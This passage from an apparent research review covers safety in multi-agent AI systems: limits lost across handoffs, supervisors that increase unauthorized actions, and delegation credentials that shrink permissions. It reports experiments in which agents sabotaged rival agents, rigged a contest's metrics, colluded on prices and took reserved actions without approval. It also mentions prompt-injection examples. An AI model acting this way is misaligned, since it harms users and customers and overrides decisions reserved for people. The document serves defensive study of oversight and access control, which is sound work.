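Small instructions can also hide a task's purpose. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-using agents on 300 tasks in which the request was innocent but carrying it out could do harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted harmfully in 73.0% of tasks when it worked alone and in 92.7% as part of a multi-agent system.

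To find out why, the researchers took 43 tasks that the model had refused when working alone but carried out as a subagent. The model acted harmfully in 27.9% of them when given the original request again, and in 79.1% when given the orchestrator's full list of subtasks instead. That list showed every step, so seeing only part of the task can't be the whole explanation. The researchers chose these tasks because they showed the effect, so they are not typical. The tasks also test for harm rather than overreach, but a subagent that can't work out what a task is for will struggle to judge its scope too.

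### Limits that lose their force

Orchestrators often misjudge what each subagent needs to know. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 33 models a list of roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information, and asking them either to assign the information to roles or to write the subagents' instructions. A model passed only if every role got exactly what it needed. The average pass rate was 17.2%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 62.0%.

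The instructions often left out background that several roles shared. Depending on how the team was arranged, models omitted it for 12% to 39% of the roles that produced work and 17% to 45% of the roles that reviewed work. A condition such as "leave payroll alone until the end of the month" is this kind of background. The benchmark checks only the instructions, so it doesn't measure how often subagents would have made mistakes as a result.

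A limit can also remain in the text but stop governing what agents do, which *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls constraint drift. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that needs security approval before it leaves the company. A reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing. The handoff mentions this but calls the approval a formality, and the next agent sends the document.

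In the experiments, the reviewing agent always identified the limit correctly, and only the handoff varied. When the handoff carried the limit over directly, no agent took a forbidden action. After several rounds of summarising, 97.2% of handoffs no longer presented the limit as binding, and agents took the forbidden action in 31.9% of runs. When the handoff deferred the problem to someone else, that share was lower (76.7%), but agents took the forbidden action more often (60.8% of runs).

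The problem was easy to fix. When the researchers replayed weakened handoffs that had led to forbidden actions in 85.2% of runs, restoring the full description of the limit reduced the rate to zero. In a related test, adding a label that the agent must stop was enough by itself to prevent forbidden actions. When the handoff named the missing approval but lacked that label, forbidden actions still occurred in 73.4% of runs. An orchestrator should therefore write "do not send until security approves" rather than "security approval pending".

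These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers designed the handoffs to weaken the limits in particular ways. In the baseline instructions, they also told the receiving agent to trust the handoff and not to treat caveats as reasons to stop.

### The same tasks with and without a supervisor

Xu and colleagues test most directly what a coordinating agent adds. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some preparation and reserves certain actions for later approval. In one, the agent has to check pending payments to suppliers and draft a batch, but must not issue any payment. The agent has tools for both the preparation and the reserved actions, and there is no attacker.

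They ran every task with a single agent, with two to eight agents working as peers, and with one to three levels of supervisors above the agents that used the tools. The table averages the results for five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed (%) | Tasks with a reserved action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1 | 0.4 |
| Peers | 86.1 | 0.7 |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9 | 2.7 |
| Two levels | 98.1 | 11.7 |
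| Three levels | 98.6 | 19.8 |

Supervisors made the systems better at finishing tasks but much worse at respecting limits. Adding a third level barely changed the completion rate but raised the rate of unauthorized actions by eight percentage points. The number of agents doesn't explain this, because groups of eight peers had as many working agents as the three-level hierarchy, and their rate of unauthorized actions stayed below 1%. But deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and tool calls, so depth itself may not be the cause.

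Xu and colleagues argue that limits get lost when a supervisor restates the task, and more than 70% of the losses they found occurred at the first handoff. A test with mixed teams supports this. When GPT-5.6 Sol supervised copies of itself, the limit was weakened or missing in nearly half of the tasks, but the workers took reserved actions in only 1.0%. When Sol supervised the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano instead, that rate rose to 24.9%, compared with about 9% for teams of only Nano. A company that uses a strong model to direct cheaper ones could therefore get a worse result than with a team of either model alone, and testing the strong model by itself would not reveal the problem.

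But lost limits can't explain all the unauthorized actions. With Qwen3.7 Plus under three levels of supervisors, the judge model found a lost limit in only 1.3% of tasks, yet the workers took a reserved action in 33.5%. The judge missed about a sixth of lost limits in a comparison with human labels, which is far too few to explain the difference. Most of these workers apparently still had the limit and acted anyway, although the same model working alone did so in only 0.2% of tasks. They may have treated a supervisor's order as the approval they were supposed to wait for.

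### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) reports experiments on groups of agents. Most of the experiments had no orchestrator, but they show how agents behave when their instructions conflict or when they have to rely on one another, as subagents often do.

In the experiment on conflicting goals, three copies of the same model each had to migrate the same Python program to a different language. They worked from separate virtual machines, and the program ran on a fourth. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic observed them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times per model.

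Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Their instructions to migrate a program did not authorize any of this.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many of the successful runs, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. But in some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview that ended in a truce, one agent first locked the others out and later reversed this.

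In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the dispute with a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result, and gave up the migrations their users had asked for. The contest was more orderly than sabotage, but the agents still made a decision that belonged to their users.

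The experiment measures how agents respond to a conflict, not how often one arises, because its three incompatible orders made a conflict unavoidable. An orchestrator could create a similar situation by accident if it gives two subagents overlapping work.

### Larger groups

Anthropic also gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

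The comparison makes the group look better than it should, because Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core folders, and about half of the group's findings came from elsewhere. Within the core folders, the cost per flaw was similar. The two methods shared only 12 findings, so using both would have found more than using either alone. The agents on the forum also built their own tools and specialised without an orchestrator.

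Their task suited a large group because an agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil another agent's work. In a harder test, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Anthropic told some groups to form their own teams, specified the teams for others, and put a single "CEO" agent in charge of the rest. All the games were bad, and how the group was organized made little difference.

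The models differed in how they shared the work. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents both shared files and merged their work.

Agents running the same model also tended to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. When agents shared a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

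In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same, and each had to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. This benefited the agents' principals and would have hurt any customers.

### Whose claims agents believed

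An orchestrator depends on its subagents' reports, so it has to judge which ones to trust. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent did not know that any scout was unreliable, but the reports overlapped enough to expose the lies. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

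Too much scepticism is also a problem. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Either agents did not share what only they knew, or the others did not give it enough weight.

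Orchestrators make this second kind of error too. In a record quoted by *Lost in Delegation*, a subagent correctly reported that a novel came out in 2016, but the orchestrator believed the date was 2022 and concluded that the subagent was wrong. An orchestrator could dismiss a subagent's warning that a task exceeds what the user agreed to in the same way.

### When a subtask displaces the goal

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal dominating the overall goal. Unlike role drift, it can happen while an agent is doing exactly its own job. In the paper's example, an agent that checks answers keeps rejecting ones that are already good enough because it aims to admit only answers beyond doubt. The repeated revisions can turn a success into a failure.

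Shen and colleagues trained a supervising model to detect and correct drift. They tested it on a team of five agents with different roles that answered search questions. Without supervision, the team scored 42.5 out of 100. An untrained supervisor that could step in at every handoff lowered the score to 35.3 and more than doubled the number of agent turns. After training, the supervisor raised the score to 47.8. Adding a supervisor therefore helps only if it leaves the team alone when it should. The scores measure correct answers, not drift, so some of the gain may have come from help other than correcting drift.

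Drift can also pass from one agent to the next. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents trade simulated stocks to maximise profit while messages pressed them to reduce emissions instead. The newer models kept to the profit goal over 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments. The takeover test used a single recorded run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

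Handoffs between agents are hard to design because a short summary may drop a limit, while a full record may show the next agent many examples of that limit being ignored.

Measuring goal drift is difficult because agents are supposed to adapt. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that the proposed measures are at an early stage and not standardized, and that drift remains hard to distinguish from acceptable changes, such as setting new priorities after new intelligence arrives.

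### The arithmetic of forty subtasks

Small risks add up when an orchestrator divides a task into many parts. Suppose each of 40 subtasks carries a 2% chance of overreach. If the subtasks are independent, the chance of at least one overreach is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55, or about 55%.

The 2% is only an illustration, and subagents that run the same model do not make errors independently, because they have the same training and tend to misjudge the same situations. Their errors also become more correlated when an orchestrator gives them instructions with the same omission or mistake.

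*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly agents' errors coincide on a set of 50 questions. For agents running the same model, the average correlation was 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If *n* agents have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Ten copies of one model were therefore worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Compared with independent agents, they were much more often all right or all wrong together.

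Correlation leaves the average number of overreaches unchanged but concentrates them in fewer runs. In each row of the table, a subtask has a 2% chance of overreach overall, so the average is 0.8 per run. The middle row shows a case where one run in ten has a flawed instruction, which gives each of its subtasks a 20% chance of overreach, and no overreach occurs in the other runs.

| How the subtasks are related | Runs with at least one overreach | Runs with five or more |
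|---|---|---|
| Independent | 55% | 0.1% |
| Shared flaw in one run in ten | 10% | 9% |
| All 40 overreach or none do | 2% | 2% |

Counting only the runs with any overreach would make the correlated systems look safer. Those systems would also be harder to test. Ten trial runs would almost certainly reveal a problem in the independent system, but would have only an 18% chance of revealing one in the system where all 40 subtasks fail together. If the trials missed it, that system would seem reliable until a single run produced 40 overreaches.

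The correlation of 0.68 is for forecasting errors, and the correlation between subagents' overreaches may be higher or lower. Researchers could easily measure this by giving many subagents the same unclear limit and counting how many cross it in each run.

### When dividing the work limits the damage

Dividing a task can also make it safer. In the migration, a subagent that can change only its own forty files can't damage the other 360, whereas a single agent doing the whole job needs access to all 400. A subagent that only runs tests may not need to change any files.

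This protection depends on someone restricting the access. Under the harness rules quoted in *MS-Eval* (2026), subagents inherit the parent's tools and workspace permissions for the task unless a configuration file overrides them. With those defaults, each of the ten subagents would have the same access as the orchestrator. Even with narrow permissions, a mistake in the shared instructions could affect all 400 files.

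Agents can also check each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a central coordinator that checked results amplified them by a factor of 4.4.

This can be true even though Xu and colleagues found that supervisors made unauthorized actions far more common. A coordinator can catch a wrong answer by comparing it with the task, but an unauthorized payment may look like a task completed well, especially if the coordinator sees only the result and left the limit out of its instructions.

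If a checker caught 80% of overreaches before they took effect, the chance of at least one getting through across the 40 subtasks would fall from 55% to about 15%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a similar general result, but it assumes errors are independent and the checker detects them at a roughly constant rate. The second assumption probably fails when the checker runs the same model as the workers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model tends to miss the same security flaws it tends to create.

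Using a different company's model helps only partly. In the forecasting study, errors from different model families still had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten such agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found that programs written by different coding agents and even in different programming languages often failed on the same cases. A checker with different information may be more useful than one with a different model. If it has the user's original request, it can notice a limit the orchestrator left out.

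The system also has to act on what the checker finds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced failed runs and found that the orchestrator of one system, Magentic-One, detected a problem in 41% of cases but rarely responded effectively. A later check can't restore a deleted home directory or take back a payment, so a second agent can prevent that kind of damage only by reviewing the action before it runs.

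## Can an agent's permissions be made to shrink as work is passed on?

If the orchestrator in the date-library migration doesn't tell its subagents that payroll is off limits, they can't know. The omission would matter much less if their credentials didn't let them edit payroll code. Under a rule for such credentials called attenuation, an agent may narrow the authority it passes to another agent but never widen it.

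Researchers have built software that enforces this rule, and in their tests it blocked every attempt to widen an agent's permissions. But an orchestrator can follow the rule and still pass on all of its own permissions. The rule also limits which tools and data a subagent can use, but not what it uses them for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing permissions at each handoff as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. In some harnesses, subagents still inherit all of their parent's tools by default.

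### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles for secure systems. Under least privilege, every program and every user has only the privileges needed to complete the job, which limits the damage if something goes wrong. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder also use the term "propagation" for when someone with access to an object authorizes another party to use it.

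The permissions an agent needs depend on the plan it chooses, so *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proposes comparing plans before setting permissions. An agent that can prepare a report locally would then not be allowed to send the records to an outside service.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. His example was a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, the patching agent that deletes firewall logs for an insider is also a confused deputy.

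Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that carries one specific permission. When a program acts on a request using the token attached to it, the program can't also use its other permissions. Delegation credentials for agents apply the same idea to chains of subagents.

### How a credential shrinks

The checks take place in ordinary software outside the model, so they work even if the model is mistaken or someone has misled it. Details vary between systems, but the process is roughly as follows:

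1. The parent agent asks the issuer for a credential for its subagent and lists the rights the subagent should have.
2. The issuer checks that the parent's own credential is valid, following the chain back to the principal.
3. The issuer checks that the parent holds every right on the list, and refuses the request if it doesn't.
4. The issuer sets an expiry no later than the parent's and lowers the number of further handoffs allowed.
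5. The issuer signs the credential, so that no agent can alter it, and records which credential it came from.
6. Whenever the subagent tries to use a tool, a gateway in front of the tool checks the credential.
7. If the principal revokes a credential, every credential derived from it stops working as well.

Some designs put more information in the credential. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), the credential lists the sender, the receiver, the permitted actions, the stated intent, the applicable policies and the expiry, and includes a digital fingerprint of the parent credential.

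Let *R* be the parent's set of rights, *t* its expiry and *d* the number of further handoffs it allows, and let *R*′, *t*′ and *d*′ be the same for the child. The issuer grants the request only if

*R*′ ⊆ *R*, *t*′ ≤ *t* and *d*′ < *d*.

If every link in a chain obeys the first condition, then *R*₃ ⊆ *R*₂ ⊆ *R*₁, and so on for any length. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves by induction that the last agent can then never hold a right that the first one lacked. Wei and Xiong add the condition that a child must keep all of its parent's obligations, such as getting a manager's approval before a report goes out. The child may also receive new obligations.

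Suppose the developer gives the migration's orchestrator a credential, and two further agents receive credentials derived from it.

| Agent | Rights | Expires | Further handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Read code, edit shipping, edit tax, run tests | 18:00 | 2 |
| Shipping subagent | Read code, edit shipping, run tests | 16:00 | 1 |
| Test runner | Read code, run tests | 15:00 | 0 |

The shipping subagent finds that a tax file uses the same date function, and asks for a credential that would let a helper edit the tax code. The issuer refuses because the shipping subagent doesn't have that right itself, though the orchestrator does. The subagent has to report the problem to the orchestrator, which can start another subagent for the tax code. None of these agents can obtain the right to edit payroll, even if the orchestrator forgets the payroll condition in every prompt it writes,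 because the developer left that right out of the original grant.

At 14:30, the developer notices that the shipping subagent has started rewriting delivery prices, and revokes its credential. The test runner's credential stops working too, although it had half an hour left before expiring. The orchestrator keeps running. The new prices stay in the code until someone changes them back.

The condition *R*′ ⊆ *R* allows the two sets to be equal, so an orchestrator could give each of its subagents all four rights and the issuer would have no grounds to refuse. Attenuation therefore stops permissions from growing, but least privilege also depends on the orchestrator requesting only the rights each subagent needs. Sun and colleagues found that models are poor at deciding what each subagent needs to know, and models may be no better at deciding what access each one needs. The zero in the last column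 is a firmer limit because it prevents the test runner from giving credentials to helpers, so the test runner can't become an orchestrator with authority to hand out.

### What revocation can stop

Cascading revocation matters because work often sits in a queue, and a subagent may start after the user has cancelled the task. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested five cases in which a worker tried to send its results after the cancellation. A fixed list of approved destinations let all five through because the destinations were still on the list. The DelegateGuard system, which checks whether every credential further up the chain is still active, blocked all five.

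Revoking an agent's authority is different from shutting it down, and different parties may hold the two powers. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) gives the example of a vendor that operates an agent for a customer. The customer can withdraw the agent's authority to act for her, while the vendor can switch it off. Summer Yue could not stop her agent from her phone, but if she could have revoked its access to her mailbox, the deletions would have stopped even with the agent still running.

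Neither power can retrieve information an agent has already sent. Revocation can also be too drastic when something only looks wrong. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. A subagent's usable authority can then be reduced in response to trouble elsewhere in the chain, before anyone revokes its credential.

### A graph of relationships or a chain of credentials

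*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, June 2026) describes a framework that keeps permissions in a central graph of relationships instead of in the credential. The graph records, for example, that Bob can view a folder and has delegated to an agent for one hour. When the agent asks to open the folder, the system checks for a chain of valid delegations from a person who can view the folder, and for an active session for the agent in a scope that covers the folder. If the hour has passed, or someone has removed Bob's access or his delegation, the request fails without anyone having to recall a token.

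*INTERSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the limits into signed credentials. Each agent has an identity card that lists the most it may ever do. To create a child agent, the parent asks a kernel, trusted software that holds the agents' signing keys. The kernel checks the parent's chain, the requested rights and the chain length, and a registry then issues the child's card. The child can't outlast its parent or move to another customer's part of the system, and revoking the parent's card invalidates the cards of all its descendants. A mistake in a company's access policy can't widen the rights on a card, because that would require forging a signature.

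Ibrahim and Li distinguish six kinds of delegation. The table shows how far each design supports them.

| Kind of delegation | Ibrahim and Li | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Full: everything the delegator may do | In the model | Possible, since a child may receive all its parent's rights |
| Scoped: only some actions or resources | In the model for resources, with a general rule for narrowing left to future work | Subset check on each new card |
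| Conditional: only while a condition holds | In the model, with a check at each request | The agent that receives a request can set conditions |
| Temporal: only for a certain time | In the model | Child expires no later than its parent |
| Depth-bounded: a maximum number of handoffs | Sketch only | Maximum chain length |
| Group: several people must approve | Sketch only | Absent |

The evidence for the two designs differs more than the table shows. Ibrahim and Li built their model in OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, and timed it on synthetic data resembling Google Drive and Slack. With up to about 786,000 relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. Some checks were much slower, and the average time was up to 2.2 times that of the same system without agents. The tests measured speed and did not involve language models or attacks.

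Ibrahim and Li also proved that an agent can gain access only if some person has that access, a valid chain of delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has a session in the right scope. The proof ties an agent's access to a person's access, but not to that of the agent directly above it. An orchestrator confined to one project could have a subagent whose session covers a different project, and the theorem would still hold if the same person had access to both. Whoever assigns the sessions would have to prevent this.

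InterSAGE has the stricter rule, but it is only a design. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave formal proofs, performance tests, implementation details and simulated attacks to later publications. Their guarantees also assume that nobody has compromised the kernel or the registry.

### Tests of working systems

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built a system that sits between agents and their tools and prevents permissions from growing as agents pass them on. A child credential covers the same action and resource as its parent, but it cannot last longer or allow more calls. In controlled scenarios, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated rights or reuse them in an unrelated session. Checking a chain of three credentials took about 0.15 milliseconds.

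DelegateGuard allowed all 45 legitimate actions in its basic test and blocked all 45 that broke the rules. Tran-Truong and colleagues treat this as a check that the software follows its specification, since every forbidden action either named a right the agent lacked or relied on a revoked credential. A more informative test used two small open models that had read malicious instructions. One model tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 runs and the other in 44 of 45. DelegateGuard stopped every attempt, and its check didn't depend on the models recognising the attack.

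Wei and Xiong also report on cA2A, which adds attenuation to a protocol that agents from different companies use to pass tasks to each other. Its developers checked 5,400 generated delegation chains, which took about 0.22 milliseconds per link. This delay is too short to be a serious obstacle to using attenuation, but none of these tests shows how attenuation affects ordinary users or how often it would stop an agent from overreaching.

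### Rights over tools do not express purpose

The shipping subagent in the example needed the right to edit the shipping code so it could convert the dates, and that right also let it rewrite delivery prices. Attenuation addresses the widening of access, and a handoff limit partly addresses the widening of roles, but an agent can still widen its task using only the rights it legitimately holds. Zou and colleagues place misuse of authorized rights outside InterSAGE's scope.

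DelegateGuard tries to narrow the gap by adding a purpose to each credential. A child credential's purpose must fall within its parent's, so an agent that summarises a contract can pass on "format the summary" but not "negotiate the contract". However, the software compares purpose labels and can't check whether an action serves the stated purpose. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also include a stated intent in AGENTCAP's credentials, but point out that the model supplies it, so it isn't trustworthy evidence of what the agent is doing.

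Wei and Xiong propose giving agents permission for specific effects rather than for tools. In their example, a user asks an assistant to prepare an expense summary and send it to her manager, Alice. Permission to send email would let the assistant send anything to anyone, so their grant permits it only to disclose this summary to Alice. If one of the receipts contains the text "also copy finance-bob", the system blocks that copy however the model interprets the instruction. This requires every service to provide an accurate, signed description of what each call can do, and Wei and Xiong have not measured such a system in use.

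Even a precisely limited permission can't prevent leaks through a channel the agent is allowed to use. In a test with several rounds of conversation, DelegateGuard cut the share of attacked workflows that leaked data from 84% to 20%. All the remaining leaks happened in code review, where the agent's legitimate task was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any check that ignores content has this weakness, because it can't distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret if the agent, the destination and the other details it examines are identical. Stopping the leak requires checking the comment's content, but a filter that blocked every message containing the protected data also stopped four of five legitimate tasks.

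### An orchestrator needs everyone's rights

Under the subset rule, an orchestrator can pass on only what it holds. If its *n* subagents need the rights *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, then its own rights *R* must satisfy

*R* ⊇ *R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₙ.

Agents further down the chain have fewer permissions, but the agent at the top holds all of them. It also reads every subagent's report, so anything that misleads a subagent can also mislead the top agent.

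Ibrahim and Li describe a planning agent that gives one subagent permission to read design documents and another permission to change the repository. If a document contains a malicious order to release the code, the reading agent can't obey because it has no access to the repository. But it could repeat the order in its report, and the planner could pass it to the coding agent. If the coding agent already has permission to release the code, the attack succeeds without any agent exceeding its permissions.

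InterSAGE limits a session between two agents to the rights that both of them hold. This prevents the confused deputy problem, in which a specialist uses its wider access on behalf of an agent with less. But agents often use a specialist to do something they have no right to do themselves, and this rule blocks that too. An orchestrator would again need the combined rights of its whole team.

One solution would be to separate the rights an agent may use from those it may pass on. AOrchestra's orchestrator already works somewhat like this, since it assigns tools it can't use itself, but no attenuation rule limits its choices. Under this separation, a misled orchestrator couldn't change the repository directly. It could still start a subagent and order it to make the change, but the orchestrator would first have to request a credential, which the system could refuse.

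### Permitted actions that add up

Attenuation limits each child credential relative to its parent, but it doesn't limit what the children can do in total. In the office-equipment example, the issuer could approve all ten $800 credentials because each is narrower than the manager's $5,000 credential, even though together they allow $8,000 in spending.

Wei and Xiong's remedy is a shared ledger. Before each purchase, the system reserves the money, and it allows the purchase only if

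reserved + spent ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the budget for the whole task. The check and the reservation happen as a single step, so two subagents can't claim the same money at the same moment. The first six purchases would come to $4,800, and the ledger would refuse the seventh. Wei and Xiong prove that this keeps a task within its budget however many agents share it, provided that the ledger works and the accounting is honest. An agent could still split one goal into several tasks with a fresh budget for each, so the principal also needs a limit across all of them.

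A ledger works for quantities someone has thought to count. Other combinations are dangerous because of what the rights do together, such as reading customer records and sending messages outside the company. AGENTCAP lets a company forbid such pairs if it identifies them in advance, and it blocked both forbidden combinations in its test. The company should also consider the rights of the whole team, since one agent can read the records and pass them to another that can send them.

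### Keys outside the chain

The PocketOS agent deleted a database with a key it had found in an unrelated file. Attenuation would not have prevented this, because the key was not derived from the agent's own credential. A subagent with very few rights could do the same if it could read that file and reach the hosting company's interface. In Wei and Xiong's architecture, agents never hold raw keys. A separate custodian keeps them and either makes the approved call itself or issues a credential that works only for that call.

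Narrowing an agent's credentials works only if the service it connects to checks them, and many don't. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 study of 7,973 reachable servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. About 41% of them offered tools without any authentication.

### When tight rights stop legitimate work

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured how stricter checks affect task completion when nobody is attacking. AGENTCAP lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. On one benchmark, GPT-4o completed about 81% of tasks without AGENTCAP and 78% with it. With Progent, a system in which a model writes the permissions for each task, it completed 68%. Progent often limited an agent to values that could be predicted from the request, so it blocked legitimate steps that needed other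 values.

Rules can also conflict in ways their author doesn't notice. In AGENTCAP's policy for a customer-service agent, the right to delete a customer required other rights that the policy didn't allow the agent to hold at the same time, so no agent could obtain it. An automatic check found the error before anyone used the policy.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard with too few permissions and with too many. When they left out the right to transmit data, it blocked all 45 legitimate actions. When they instead added one outside address "for convenience", every legitimate action still worked, but 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. The person setting the permissions would notice the missing right immediately but might not notice the extra one until someone exploited it, which gives people a reason to grant too much.

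Poorly designed controls add to the problem. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* describes the old principle of psychological acceptability, which says that users won't set protections correctly if the way of specifying them makes no sense to them. PocketOS's account-wide token may be an example, since Railway had not made its narrower tokens obvious. The experiments with AGENTCAP and DelegateGuard did not involve people choosing permissions, so they can't show how often tight limits lead users to grant broad permissions.

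A refusal is less likely to have that effect if the agent can use it to choose another action. AGENTCAP tells the agent why it refused a call, so the agent can look for a permitted alternative. In Wei and Xiong's example, the assistant could prepare the expense summary on the user's own device or send her receipts to an outside service. The system offers the local plan first. If she wants the outside service, the system asks her only for the additional right to send the receipts there, and names the receipts that the service would receive.

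## When should an agent stop and ask, and does human approval work?

An agent has good reason to stop and ask when an action would be hard to undo, affect other people, cost a lot, or go beyond what the instruction clearly covers. But asking helps only if the person reads the question, and people who see many questions often don't. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command that appeared among their routine prompts. An automatic checker caught most of the same commands, but such checkers do much worse when an action looks harmless but is unauthorized.

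### When a question is worth asking

An agent escalates when it stops to ask a person before acting. An agent that never escalates has to guess, and it will sometimes overreach. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, agents that consulted the principal overreached less often. But an agent that asks about every step leaves the user with much of the work she wanted to hand over.

Let *p* be the probability that the user would object to an action, *L* the loss if it goes ahead anyway, *c* the cost of interrupting her, and *h* the probability that she notices the problem when asked. Asking is worthwhile if

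*h* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

Irreversibility, effects on others and high cost all raise *L*, the loss from an unwanted action. Doubt about the instruction raises *p*, the probability that the action is unwanted. If an unwanted action would cost $1,000 and one such action in a hundred is unwanted, asking saves $10 on average when the user is fully attentive, but only $1.36 when she notices 13.6% of problems. Each question also interrupts the user and may make her less attentive to the next, which would reduce the savings from later questions.

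An agent can be unsure about a fact, such as which of two files called final_report.pdf the user means, or about its permission, such as whether it may permanently delete a file. It may need to ask for permission even when it knows everything about the file.

### How models decide whether to ask

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on this decision. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse.

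The benchmark includes 48 matched pairs of scenarios, 12 for each of four features. The scenarios in a pair are meant to differ only in that feature. The table shows how much less often the models chose to act when the feature gave them more reason to hold back.

| Feature | Difference between the two versions | Fall in how often models acted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The user asks the agent to move a meeting, or only to review the calendar for conflicts | 78 to 100 |
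| Reversibility | The agent can undo the action, or it can't | 17 to 63 |
| Stakes | A mistake would cost little, or a lot | 0 to 65 |
| Visibility | Only the user sees the result, or other people do too | −2 to 17 |

Models reacted strongly when the user had not requested the action, but hardly at all to who would see the result. By contrast, the students who used OpenClaw in the earlier study most wanted the agent to ask before it emailed a professor. The results for single features are rough because each rests on three families of scenarios, and 13 of the 24 pairs for stakes and reversibility also differed in other ways.

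Benchmarks of this kind usually score a model by how often it agrees with human annotators. To show the weakness of that measure, Pochampally wrote a rule that only looks for keywords. It requests information if the text contains one of 15 phrases, such as those that signal a missing fact, asks for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule matched the annotators' majority answer 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs (19%), compared with 46% to 71% for the models. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so comparing it with the models isn't fair, but the result shows that a high score is possible without attending to what matters.

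The annotators' answers are also a doubtful standard. The three annotators, who were computer science students, all agreed on 79 of the 156 scenarios and reached no majority on seven. A more serious problem for measuring overreach is that most of them favoured acting in 8 of the 12 scenarios where the user had not asked for the action. A model that left the calendar alone because the user only wanted a review could therefore lose points.

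The format of a scenario can also affect whether a model chooses to act. Pochampally put 48 of the scenarios to each model in five formats, for example with the four options in a different order or with no options. The share of cases in which a model chose to act shifted by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by up to 52.5 points for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B.

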